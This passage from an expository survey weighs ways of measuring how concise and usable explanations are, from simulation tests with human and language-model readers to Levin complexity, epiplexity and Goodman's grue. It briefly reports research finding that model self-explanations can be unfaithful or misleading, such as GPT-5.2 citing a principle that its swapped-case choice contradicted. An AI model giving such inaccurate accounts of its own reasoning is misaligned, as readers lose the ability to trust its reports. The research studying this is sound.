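precision = (questions in *C*\* where the model gives the answer the reader inferred) / (all questions in *C*\*)

Generality measures how varied the questions are:

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in *C*\*)

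For example, if a reader can infer answers to six questions out of ten, and the model gives the expected answer to five of those six, the precision is 5/6, or 83%, because the other four questions are not counted. One measure of similarity divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. An explanation that only helps with near-identical questions will have low generality, however precise it is.

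Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require several facts. Paid annotators read each model's explanations and inferred its answers to related questions. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, which is low for questions with two possible answers. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made little difference.

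Annotators also rated the explanations for plausibility, meaning factual correctness and coherence. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so Chen and colleagues do not think noisy ratings explain the result. They conclude that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

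### Tests on newer language models

Later tests cover more tasks and newer models, and their results are mixed. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended writing by GPT-4 Turbo. No reader can predict the exact wording of a summary, so annotators checked whether the elements listed as important in an explanation appeared in the model's next output. Precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. An explanation of a summary can be a general policy, such as including the key event, whereas medical advice depends on each patient's symptoms. Checking a list against an output is easier than predicting the output, so these figures reflect whether the model followed its explanation more than how much effort a reader needs to use it.

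Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with other language models as the predictors instead of people. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. The predictor then had to say what the model would decide about another patient, who differed in no more than two features. Chen and colleagues had measured accuracy only with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues also measured it without, and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

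normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, is 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. However, roughly 5% to 15% of their explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue, killing four men, rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

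*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help five language-model predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. The predictors in both studies of the newest models were programs, so it is still unknown how much the same explanations would have helped people.

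### Why the reader belongs in the measure

The main argument for measuring simulation is that explanations exist to help people understand something. Complexity is a fault because it gets in the way of this, so a measure of complexity should go up when an explanation becomes harder for people to use. A bit count fails this test, as rules 45 and 240 show. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) object to scoring explanations on faithfulness and conciseness together, because both describe only the explanation and do not show whether it is useful to the person receiving it.

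This argument applies only if people will read the explanation, so it doesn't count against ARC's proposal for explanations that nobody will read. It also doesn't show that length is a bad proxy for ease of use.

A simulation score also depends on an explanation's faithfulness, not only its complexity. The explanation that all birds can fly is short and easy to apply, but readers who use it to predict the model's answer about penguins fail because it is false of the model. A low score can therefore mean either that readers could not use the explanation or that they used it correctly and it was wrong. Researchers can separate the two by comparing equally faithful explanations, like table A and automaton B, or by marking readers against what the explanation implies instead of what the system does. They should also record how long each prediction takes, since a reader who needs three hours can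 get the same mark as one who needs three seconds.

### Why human simulation is hard to measure

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of human labour required. For each explanation of a yes/no answer, Chen and colleagues used ten related questions and three annotators per question, or 30 judgements. The annotators first had to get at least nine questions right in an eleven-question exam, and the researchers answered their queries while they worked. Gross and colleagues scored 15,402 pairs of networks and proofs by computer. At 30 judgements per pair, human annotators would have to make more than 460,000 judgements. The usual reply is that researchers need human tests only to validate an automated substitute, such as a language model that makes the predictions.

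Human simulation studies are expensive, so their samples are small. Most of the confidence intervals in Hase and Bansal's results extend about nine points either side of the estimate. Reducing that to three points would take about nine times as much data, or nearly 20,000 responses. The study would also need more test items, because everyone who worked on a given task saw the same ones, and the results might not hold for others. But a study may not need that much precision to find the effects that matter, since an explanation that improves accuracy by one or two points is not much use.

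Results from one group of readers are difficult to apply to readers with different expertise. Hase and Bansal recruited students with some technical training because the explanations involved conditional probabilities. Their figures may not hold for someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan. Readers also fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. Chen and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer that pigs can use chopsticks. But if the model does not represent pigs as omnivores, it may answer that they cannot without contradicting its explanation.

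Readers may not even agree on whether an explanation applies. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks, but others did not, because the explanation did not give those animals' lifespans. Chen and colleagues told annotators to infer only what the explanation logically implied, using common sense. Agreement on the yes/no questions was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those who favour simulation can accept some of this variation as a real difference in complexity between readers. If an explanation is simple for a statistician and difficult for a patient, the measure should reflect that.

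Practice can affect any test with two rounds. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied the same 16 examples twice and made the same predictions twice, so they might have improved even without explanations. People who did badly the first time through bad luck would also tend to do better the second time. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the largest gains came from groups whose initial accuracy was above average or very close to it. A control group that repeated the test without explanations would measure the effect of practice directly, but the effect was probably small here because accuracy fell slightly with three of the five methods. Participants also could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found them hard to remember, which may have reduced the gains.

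The result depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. Hong and Roth used seven kinds of follow-up question for each of 50 original questions. When the follow-up added context, people's accuracy rose from 76% to 82% with the explanation. When GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up, their accuracy fell from 56% to 54%. When the follow-up replaced a word such as "all" with "some", people were already right 82% of the time without the explanation, which left little room for improvement.

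Test inputs can also be unnatural, like the altered film review, which described a film as "vibrant with devoid events". If an altered input is too far from the original, the test measures general knowledge. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and a follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing similar cases from real records, which is easier with tables of data than with conversation. No set of inputs is right for every purpose, and Chen and colleagues think that a model's users and developers should choose the set they care about. The score is relative to the inputs, just as a measure of conciseness is relative to its reference language, so the researcher has to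 state which inputs were used.

### Persuasive explanations

Herman worries that human tests favour persuasive explanations. Unlike the other difficulties, this bias would not be removed by collecting more data. It could even grow if journals mostly publish the methods that do best in human tests, because later researchers will copy those methods, including any features that make the explanations agreeable without making them accurate.

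Herman proposes two remedies. The first is to produce an explanation in two stages. A researcher might fit a decision tree with 40 levels as faithfully as possible, and then cut it to 10 levels for the reader. Faithfulness in the first stage does not require human subjects to measure, so the researcher can see how much the second stage gives up. The second remedy is to include the reader's expectations openly in the quantity that the explanation-writing program minimises, by adding the term

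*C* × Σ (output the user expects − output the explanation predicts)²

where the sum is over inputs and *C*, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the user trusts their own judgement. This makes the concession to the user explicit and adjustable. But Herman acknowledges that any human trait missing from the formula would still cause hidden bias, and that recording what a person knows is expensive and never complete.

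Prediction tests already give some protection against misleading explanations. Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it write explanations for the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so fluent arguments for something the model did not believe scored badly. Hase and Bansal balance their inputs, so if an explanation only confirms a reader's belief that the system is always right, the reader will predict just half of the outputs correctly.

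These tests cannot establish that an explanation gives the system's actual reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes were written without access to the original model's workings, yet they improved predictions almost as much. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 31.7% with the substitutes and 35.9% with the models' own explanations. Most of the gain therefore came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer. Researchers who need faithful explanations have to test for faithfulness separately.

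## Measures that combine length, effort and the reader's knowledge

Several measures fall between counting an explanation's bits and testing it on readers. Some add a penalty to the bit count for running time or unfamiliar concepts. Others replace the human reader with a program with limited time and memory. The appeal of these measures depends largely on whether a computer can calculate them without tests on people.

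### Charging for running time

The best-known way to include effort comes from the theory of computation. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) attributes it to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The Levin complexity of an object *x* is

Kt(*x*) = min (|*p*| + log₂ *t*)

where the minimum is over all programs *p* that produce *x*, |*p*| is the program's length in bits and *t* is the number of steps it takes. To score one particular explanation, one can calculate the sum |*p*| + log₂ *t* for that explanation alone, without looking for a better program.

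Suppose the automaton takes 60 bits, made up of the 22 counted earlier and an assumed 38 to specify for a machine how an elementary automaton works. Its 10,000 updates add log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, for a total of 73. Table A scores about 1,027, because it has 1,024 bits of outputs and a look-up takes perhaps ten steps. The automaton still gets a much better score, even though a person needs nearly three hours to use it. It would have to run for about 2⁹⁶⁷ steps to score as badly as the table.

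The logarithm is used because moving a program from one kind of computer to another typically adds a fixed number of bits to its length but multiplies its running time by a constant factor. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains that taking the logarithm of the running time turns this multiplication into an addition, like the change in length.

Levin's sum also measures how hard a program is to find. A computer can try all programs in parallel, giving each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. It then reaches a program *p* after about 2^|*p*| × *t* steps, and the logarithm of that number is |*p*| + log₂ *t*. This search makes Levin complexity computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, as *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) notes, but it is too slow to be practical. The 60-bit program makes about ten million updates to produce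 all 1,024 outputs, so the search could take 2⁸³ steps, or hundreds of millions of years at a billion steps a second. As with Kolmogorov complexity, researchers can use an upper limit instead, which requires no human subjects. But someone who receives an explanation does not have to search for it, so the difficulty of finding it should not count towards how complex it is for them.

A penalty proportional to time is closer to what a reader experiences, since twice as many updates take twice as long. The table shows the scores with a penalty of one bit per step, for systems with ten and twenty input bits.

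| Score in bits | Table, 10 input bits | Automaton, 10 input bits | Table, 20 input bits | Automaton, 20 input bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,024 | 60 | 1,048,576 | 61 |
| Length + log₂ of steps | 1,027 | 73 | 1,048,580 | 75 |
| Length + steps | 1,034 | 10,060 | 1,048,596 | 20,061 |

With ten input bits, the penalty proportional to the number of steps moves the table into first place. With twenty, the table is so long that the automaton ranks first again. The result also depends on the rate. The two explanations score the same at about a tenth of a bit per step for ten input bits, and at about 52 bits per step for twenty. The theory of computation doesn't determine this rate, because the rate represents how a reader would trade an extra line to look through against an extra calculation. The table's length matters little to a reader who has it on paper, but a great deal to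 one who must memorise it. Researchers could estimate the rate only by testing people, after which a computer could do the scoring.

Another option is a fixed time limit. The time-bounded version of Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the object within a given number of steps. A limit of 100 steps per answer excludes the automaton and leaves only the table. Lipton's requirement that a person finish the calculation in reasonable time is such a limit, and here too someone has to choose the number.

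Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, suggest using computational depth, which is time-bounded complexity minus complexity with no time limit. It is large when something has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. If rule 45 has no shortcut, its table of outputs has a depth of more than 900 bits, because a program with a tight time limit has to store nearly all 1,024 outputs. Rule 240 has about the same plain length, but its depth is close to zero because "return the first bit" is both short and fast.

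Kushwaha and colleagues, however, treat this difficulty of extracting a pattern as only one of six aspects of understandability. The others are perceptual quality, memory cost, cohesion, logical consistency and semantic fit. Memory cost depends partly on how familiar the reader is with the concepts, which neither length nor running time measures.

### Charging for unfamiliar concepts

Kolmogorov complexity leaves the choice of computer open. To measure what people find simple, Dessalles (2011) proposes in *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* that the computer should be the observer, with that person's knowledge and computing abilities. Picking out one person among seven billion takes 33 bits, but an observer needs far fewer to pick out a friend or a celebrity.

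Dessalles avoids testing observers by ranking items according to how many results a search engine returns. In a list of recent American presidents, Barack Obama took 0 bits to specify, John Kennedy 1 and George H. Bush 3. This method is easy to apply, but it reflects what an average web user has heard of, so each president would get the same score whether the observer was a historian or a child.

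*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a workshop paper by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), makes a more elaborate proposal for explanations of neural networks. It starts from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model of some data minimises the length of the model plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it. The paper treats the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model. The length of the explanation is then its complexity, and the length of the corrections measures its lack of faithfulness. Because researchers can inspect a network exactly, they can set a minimum standard of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that meets it, instead of trading one length against the other.

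The complexity of an explanation still depends on the reader, and Gauderis and colleagues want to avoid asking one. They therefore replace it with a larger quantity that they can split in two. Suppose a researcher divides a network *M* into parts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, draws a diagram *D* of how the parts connect, and has a scheme *I* that assigns a human concept to each part. The total cost is

L(*M*, *I*) = [L(*D*) + L(*f*₁) + … + L(*f*ₙ)] + L(*I*)

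where L is length in bits. The square brackets contain the representation cost, which depends on the network and the code for describing it. The last term is the interpretation cost, which depends on how far the parts are from concepts the reader already has.

If *E* is the resulting explanation, then

L(*E*) ≤ L(*M*, *I*)

Anyone who has the parts, the diagram and the scheme can work out the explanation from them, so its shortest description can be no longer than the three together, plus a small constant for the instructions that combine them. The published proof omits this constant. The total is only an upper bound, so reducing it does not always shorten the explanation.

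Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each part or connection in the diagram. As a single block, the classifier has 256 parameters and three diagram elements, which total 2,096 bits. Splitting it into a shared layer, an animal section and a colour section reduces the total to 1,824 bits. The colour section still receives an unnecessary signal from the animal pathway, and removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

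These are all representation costs. The only claim about the interpretation cost is that separating colour from animal does not raise it. That is plausible in this case, but it leaves the half of the formula that concerns the reader without a number.

In the running example, the choice of code determines whether the table or the automaton has the shorter description. With these bit counts, table A is one part with two connections, which takes 48 bits for the diagram and 1,024 for the contents. The automaton's rule takes only 8 bits, but a diagram that shows every update separately has 10,000 boxes and takes more than 160,000 bits, so the table is much shorter. If the code has an instruction for "repeat 1,000 times", the diagram shrinks to a few dozen bits, which makes the automaton shorter than the table. Only the first code includes the reader's work, and it does so by accident, because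 it uses bits for every step.

### When compression helps

Gauderis and colleagues call it a refinement when a researcher divides a network differently without changing its behaviour. A compressive refinement does not increase the representation cost. It lowers the total, or leaves it the same, exactly when

fall in representation cost ≥ rise in interpretation cost

Cutting the connection in the classifier saves 80 bits, so it is worthwhile unless relating the new parts to the reader's concepts takes more than 80 extra bits. One of these bit counts can fall while the other rises, for example when a researcher replaces parts that each closely match one concept with fewer parts that combine concepts in complicated ways.

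This criterion rearranges the formula for the total, so it is true, but it does not provide a way to find the rise in interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that whenever one version of a network has a description no longer than another's, it is also no harder to interpret. They call a code with this property comonotonic. Under such a code, every compressive refinement satisfies the criterion, because the right-hand side is never positive.

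A researcher builds the code by giving the shortest descriptions to structures that people will probably find easy, such as those that are hierarchical or have few active parts. Calculating the resulting score requires no human subjects. Testing whether the code is comonotonic does require them, and the workshop paper contains no such experiment. The only support it offers is earlier studies in which compressing networks often gave interpretable results.

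The choice of code reflects a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi state in two forms. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of such a class to later work. The alternative is that networks rely heavily on alien concepts, ideas that matter to a network's calculations but that nobody can translate into human terms.

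Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for the conjecture, though they call its weak form "load-bearing" for interpretability research. Ayonrinde also co-wrote the workshop paper, which adopts the weak form as its reason for expecting compression to uncover concepts people can understand.

Gauderis and colleagues are nonetheless right to say that "none of our formal results assume explanatory optimism to be true". The upper bound holds whatever the reader's concepts are, the criterion is algebraic, and the guarantee about comonotonic codes applies only to someone who has such a code. But the practical advice to minimise representation cost instead of the total needs more than these results. It also needs a code that actually follows ease of interpretation.

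Explanatory optimism would not provide that code even if it were true, because it is the conjecture that understandable accounts exist, not that shorter accounts are easier to understand. In the strong form, people also get sufficient time, memory devices and other aids. The automaton counts as understandable on those terms, since someone with a pencil and enough time can work out any output.

If the conjecture fails for some network, Gauderis and colleagues expect the failure to be detectable, because with a comonotonic code, a network whose parts have no simpler interpretation also has no successful compressive refinement. This safeguard works only if the code is right. If the code rewards having few active parts, a network with a few parts that each represent an alien concept would be compressed successfully, and the score would not show that the result was incomprehensible.

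They also worry that dividing a network into simple parts could produce an unmanageably large diagram. Their answer is compositional sparsity, the result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into pieces with only a few inputs each. The number of pieces grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The automaton meets this condition, since each update depends on three cells, but it still takes 10,000 updates. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty when they say that standard complexity assumes unlimited computing capacity and so models humans poorly.

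### Usable information

A measure can instead assume an observer with limited abilities from the beginning. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need for this with encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, an intercepted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Any actual reader can use only the decrypted text.

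Their definition begins with a set *V* of predictors, which represents everything the observer is able to do. Each predictor takes some information *X* and gives a probability for each possible value of *Y*. If a predictor gives the true value a probability *q*, its error is −log₂ *q* bits. H(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average error that any predictor in *V* achieves with the help of *X*, and H(*Y*) is the lowest average error without it. The usable information is the difference:

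I(*X* → *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals Shannon's measure. With a smaller *V*, decrypting a message can increase the usable information, although it cannot increase Shannon's measure.

To apply this to explanations, suppose we draw one of the 256 elementary rules at random, run it for 1,000 steps on ten cells, and ask a predictor for the first cell of the result. The predictor receives the starting cells and an explanation of the system, but it can perform only 100 operations and store very little. If the explanation is a table, the predictor looks up the answer and is always right. Given the rule instead, it does well on rules that have a shortcut, such as 240, and probably little better than guessing on rule 45. The limit on storage matters because a predictor that already held all 256 tables would need only the rule's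 number. Usable information therefore depends on effort and prior knowledge, but it doesn't depend on the explanation's length unless *V* makes long explanations hard to read.

This measure is very close to Hase and Bansal's simulation test, except that it measures the gain in bits, which also reflect the reader's confidence. A reader who gives the right answer a probability of 50% has an error of 1 bit. If a misleading explanation reduces that probability to 10%, the error rises to 3.3 bits, so the explanation scores −2.3 bits on this question. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this score for single cases and notes that it can be negative. The score would have penalized the explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment whenever they made people more confident in a wrong prediction.

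The average score, by contrast, is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that every observer be able to ignore *X* and predict as if it were absent. Additional information therefore cannot hurt the best predictor. People cannot always ignore information, as some of Hong and Roth's participants showed. The definition also uses the best predictor in *V*, whereas studies of people usually report the average participant's performance.

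A computer can estimate usable information when *V* is a set of programs. *Data Checklist* (2024), for instance, uses language models fine-tuned on the task. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of such estimates for sets that are not too flexible, and using four times as many examples typically halves that bound. When *V* is meant to be the set of predictions a human reader could make, nobody can write that set down, so the researcher has to test people or find programs that predict as people do.

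### Epiplexity

Usable information shows how well a limited observer can predict. It does not show how much the observer had to learn in order to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate these. For data *X* and a time limit *T*, let *P*\* be the program that minimises

|*P*| + average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)

among all programs that run within the limit, where *P*(*X*) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer with that much time can extract. The second term, calculated for *P*\*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

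A pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from Levin complexity. It can turn a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The output has low Levin complexity because a short, fast program that includes the seed produces it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer without the seed, the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full million bits, and the epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer could learn, is almost zero.

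Their experiment with cellular automata is close to the running example. They ran three elementary rules for 48 steps on 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final cells from the initial ones. Rule 15 works like rule 240, except that each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. The models learned it quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, which produces apparently random patterns, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was low. They improved slowly throughout training on rule 54, where epiplexity was high and entropy was moderate.

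Low epiplexity can therefore mean that the data has little structure to learn or that the observer cannot learn it, and one needs the entropy to tell which. Epiplexity is also a property of data, and Finzi and colleagues designed it to help choose training data. But they also define a version in which the observer receives a fixed string in advance. That string could be an explanation, and its value would be how much it reduced the entropy or the structure left to learn. Nobody appears to have tried this, and Gauderis and colleagues mention epiplexity only as a direction for future work.

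The same system can be easy to predict in one direction and hard in the other. When Finzi and colleagues trained a model on eight steps of rule 30, it learned to predict the final cells from the initial ones as well as possible, but did persistently worse at working backwards. An explanation that lets readers predict a system's output may do little to help them find an input that produces a given output.

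Estimating epiplexity requires no human subjects. The simpler method is to train a neural network and add up how far its error at each step exceeds its final error. If the errors were 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate would be 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Finzi and colleagues describe this as a heuristic. Their more rigorous method, in which one network learns from examples that another generates, is typically two to ten times slower. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

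The observer in these estimates is a neural network limited to a set number of arithmetic operations. A person can do far fewer but may notice at a glance that a pattern is rotating. Finzi and colleagues allow researchers to replace this time limit with a limit on memory or on the kinds of function the observer can use, which could make the observer more like a person. Researchers would have to test real readers to choose limits that match them, but could then reuse those limits for many explanations.

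## Whether any measure of conciseness is independent of the user

Calling a measure of conciseness user-independent may mean that it can be computed without testing readers, that everyone who scores the same explanation gets the same number, or that the number does not depend on anyone's choice of language.

The automaton's 22 bits are independent of the user only in the first two senses. Counting them requires no test subjects, and anyone who follows the stated conventions gets 22. But eight of those bits specify rule 45 in a code that gives all 256 rules numbers of equal length. Another code could write rule 45 as 0 and every other rule as 1 followed by its usual eight bits. The explanation that uses rule 45 would then take 15 bits and the one that uses rule 240 would take 23, instead of 22 each.

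Assessors can also disagree when the measure doesn't involve a reader. Two researchers who find programs of different lengths for the same explanation will report different upper bounds on its Kolmogorov complexity.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The standard answer to the problem of language is a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Let K<sub>U</sub>(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* for programs that run on a computer U. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

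|K<sub>U</sub>(*x*) − K<sub>V</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with LISP and Python. A Python interpreter written in LISP is a LISP program that runs Python programs. Putting it in front of any Python program produces a LISP program, so the shortest LISP program for a given output is longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

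The constant is the same for every *x*, so it hardly matters for an object that takes a billion bits to describe, but it can matter for explanations short enough for people to read. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which proposes a formal language of thought, calls the choice of machine a "fundamental problem" for short sequences. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) states that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

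Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Suppose *c* is 300 bits. Changing the language could then lengthen one explanation by 300 bits and shorten another by 300, so the gap between them could change by up to 600. A 60-bit automaton would still have a shorter description than a table of 1,024 coin tosses, which almost certainly can't be described in much less than 1,024 bits. But if one explanation takes 60 bits and another takes 90, the theorem does not rule out the opposite order in the other language. The actual change may be much smaller than 600 bits, but we can't tell from the theorem.

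The theorem also applies only to shortest programs. It doesn't cover the length of an explanation as someone actually wrote it, or other measures such as the entropy of a feature attribution.

### Grue emeralds and grouped pixels

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example of how language affects simplicity. A stone is "grue" if it is green and first observed before the start of 2030, or blue and first observed later. A stone is "bleen" if it is blue and first observed before the start of 2030, or green and first observed later. Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, uses the start of 2020, but a date still in the future works better.

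Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. One might hope to choose the shorter hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | In English | In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds are always green | All emeralds are green (4 words) | All emeralds are grue if first observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise (12 words) |
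| Emeralds first observed from 2030 on are blue | All emeralds are green if first observed before 2030 and blue otherwise (12 words) | All emeralds are grue (4 words) |

Speakers of either language can object that the other hides a long definition inside a single word. Speakers of the second language have to define "green" using "grue", "bleen" and a date, just as English speakers have to define "grue" using "green", "blue" and a date. The definitions are equally long, so counting their words does not show which vocabulary is more basic.

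Feature attributions raise the same problem without any strange words. Bhatt and colleagues measure an attribution's complexity by the entropy of the features' shares of the total importance. Suppose an explanation of why a network labeled a photograph "dog" divides all the importance equally among the 100 pixels of the dog's ear. Each pixel's share is 0.01, so the entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6. If a researcher groups the same pixels as one region, that region has all the importance and the entropy is 0.

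The choice of unit can change which of two explanations is simpler. Suppose another explanation gives equal importance to three pixels, each in a different region. Its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1, whether the researcher counts pixels or regions. It is therefore simpler than the ear explanation when the unit is a pixel but more complex when the unit is a region.

Some changes of unit leave the order of the two scores unchanged. Doubling the image's resolution in both directions, for example, splits each pixel into four, which adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to both. The order can change when the new units group some pixels more than others. No constant limits how much a score can change across all attributions, because counting a region of a million equally important pixels as one unit would lower its score from about 13.8 to 0.

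### How to make any theory short

The trivialization argument generalizes Goodman's example to every theory. Suppose the shortest known statement of a theory in some language is a long string of characters. We can define a second language as the first plus one character, Σ, which stands for the whole string, so that the theory is one character long in the second language.

Scorzato (2016), in *A simple model of scientific progress*, applies this to general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics, which has a lengthy central formula and about thirty free parameters. One can define a variable, Ξ, that encodes all their equations, and write the fundamental laws of physics as Ξ = 0. Ξ can even be a single number, formed by writing each equation as a string of digits and joining the strings end to end.

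*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to design a computer that works just like an existing one, except that a very short program makes it run a chosen long program. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because an interpreter for the new computer must contain the long program, which makes the theorem's constant at least about as large as the reduction in program length.

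No language can make every theory short at once. Only two programs are one bit long, for example, so at most two objects can have a one-bit description. But someone comparing two explanations only needs a language that makes their preferred one short. An advocate of table A could use a language in which one symbol stands for the whole table. If such languages are allowed, we cannot settle any dispute about simplicity by comparing lengths.

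Some philosophers reply that these languages are artificial because their words do not correspond to natural kinds. Scorzato is not persuaded, since no one has given a convincing account of natural kinds. Scientists also regularly adopt concepts that seem odd at first, such as quarks or Einstein's revised concept of time, and ruling them out in advance would be a mistake.

### Charging for measurable concepts

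Scorzato replies that a theory has to be testable. A physicist who reads only "Σ" cannot compare it with an experiment without knowing how to measure Σ, or how Σ relates to something measurable. Scorzato therefore includes in a theory's length the definitions that connect its vocabulary to measurable concepts. The trivialization argument succeeds only if Σ is measurable, and its supporters have not shown that Σ always is.

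To test measurability, Scorzato requires that the result of a measurement be a single range of values with no gaps. If a laboratory report gave a temperature as "either 29.31 ± 0.01 °C or 32.05 ± 0.01 °C", a reader would assume a mistake and repeat the measurement. A concept that fails this test is not measurable, though passing it does not prove that a concept is measurable.

Scorzato later turned this into a definition of the complexity of a theory *T*:

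C(*T*) = min length(*P*)

where *P* is a statement of all the theory's assumptions. The minimum is over all available languages and sets of basic measurable properties that preserve the theory's testable content. Nobody has to choose a language, because every theory gets the one that suits it best. Without the requirement of measurability, the minimum would always be one character.

### A ball on a mushroom-shaped table

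To show that a convenient concept can fail the test, Scorzato considers a small ball on a billiard table shaped like a mushroom, with a curved cap and a rectangular stem. The ball does not spin, and friction is negligible. The usual description gives the ball's position and momentum, and the laws of motion follow from a formula for its energy:

*H* = *p*²/2*m* + *V*

Here *p* is the momentum, *m* is the mass, and *V* is zero on the table and infinite outside it. The laws take about 35 characters, plus a few more for the shape of the table.

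A different set of coordinates makes the laws much shorter. We can label every possible path of the ball with ξ, the ball's position and momentum on that path at a starting time. The ball never leaves its path, so its label never changes, and the law of motion is "ξ = constant".

A physicist who adopts this language could still measure positions in the ordinary way. The theory would then need a rule for converting ξ into a position at each later time, and the formulas for this become longer with every bounce. The physicist could avoid this by restating the original laws, but then the theory would be no shorter in the new language.

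The physicist could instead try to measure ξ directly. This is easy at the starting time, when ξ is the same as the ordinary position and momentum. But motion on this table is chaotic, so balls with almost identical starting points soon move in very different directions. After a few bounces, a range of ξ one or two millimetres wide corresponds to many separate slivers of the table. With instruments accurate only to a millimetre, the physicist cannot tell whether the ball is in a sliver or in a gap between slivers, and so can no longer measure ξ. Defining new labels at each later time would make them measurable again, but the theory would then need about as many basic concepts as there are measurements.

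The billiard is a convincing counterexample to the claim that the trivial language always works. Scorzato expects similar obstacles in most real theories, because they combine assumptions from many fields and chaos in one field restricts the language for all of them. The argument also applies to other measures, such as the number of entities, if they count definitions toward complexity and treat a whole expression as more complex than any of its parts. It rules out the obvious choice of ξ but does not prove that every short formulation fails, and Scorzato accepts that some other choice might be measurable.

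### Where the reply does not help

Scorzato concedes that measurability does not exclude "grue". Anyone who can see a stone's colour and knows when it was first observed can tell whether it is grue. Curve fitting is similar, because a change of variables can make a complicated curve simple, and the new variables are easy to calculate from the old. Even an idealized solar system may be too simple for the argument to work. Scorzato replies that these are toy models with too few consequences to represent real science.

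Many explanations of small systems are toy models in this sense. The automaton has 1,024 possible inputs, and anyone can read each input and output exactly. A single symbol that stands for all of table A has consequences that are as easy to test as those of rule 45, so measurability gives no reason to prefer the rule's vocabulary. The dog's ear is also measurable, because its importance is the sum of its pixels' scores.

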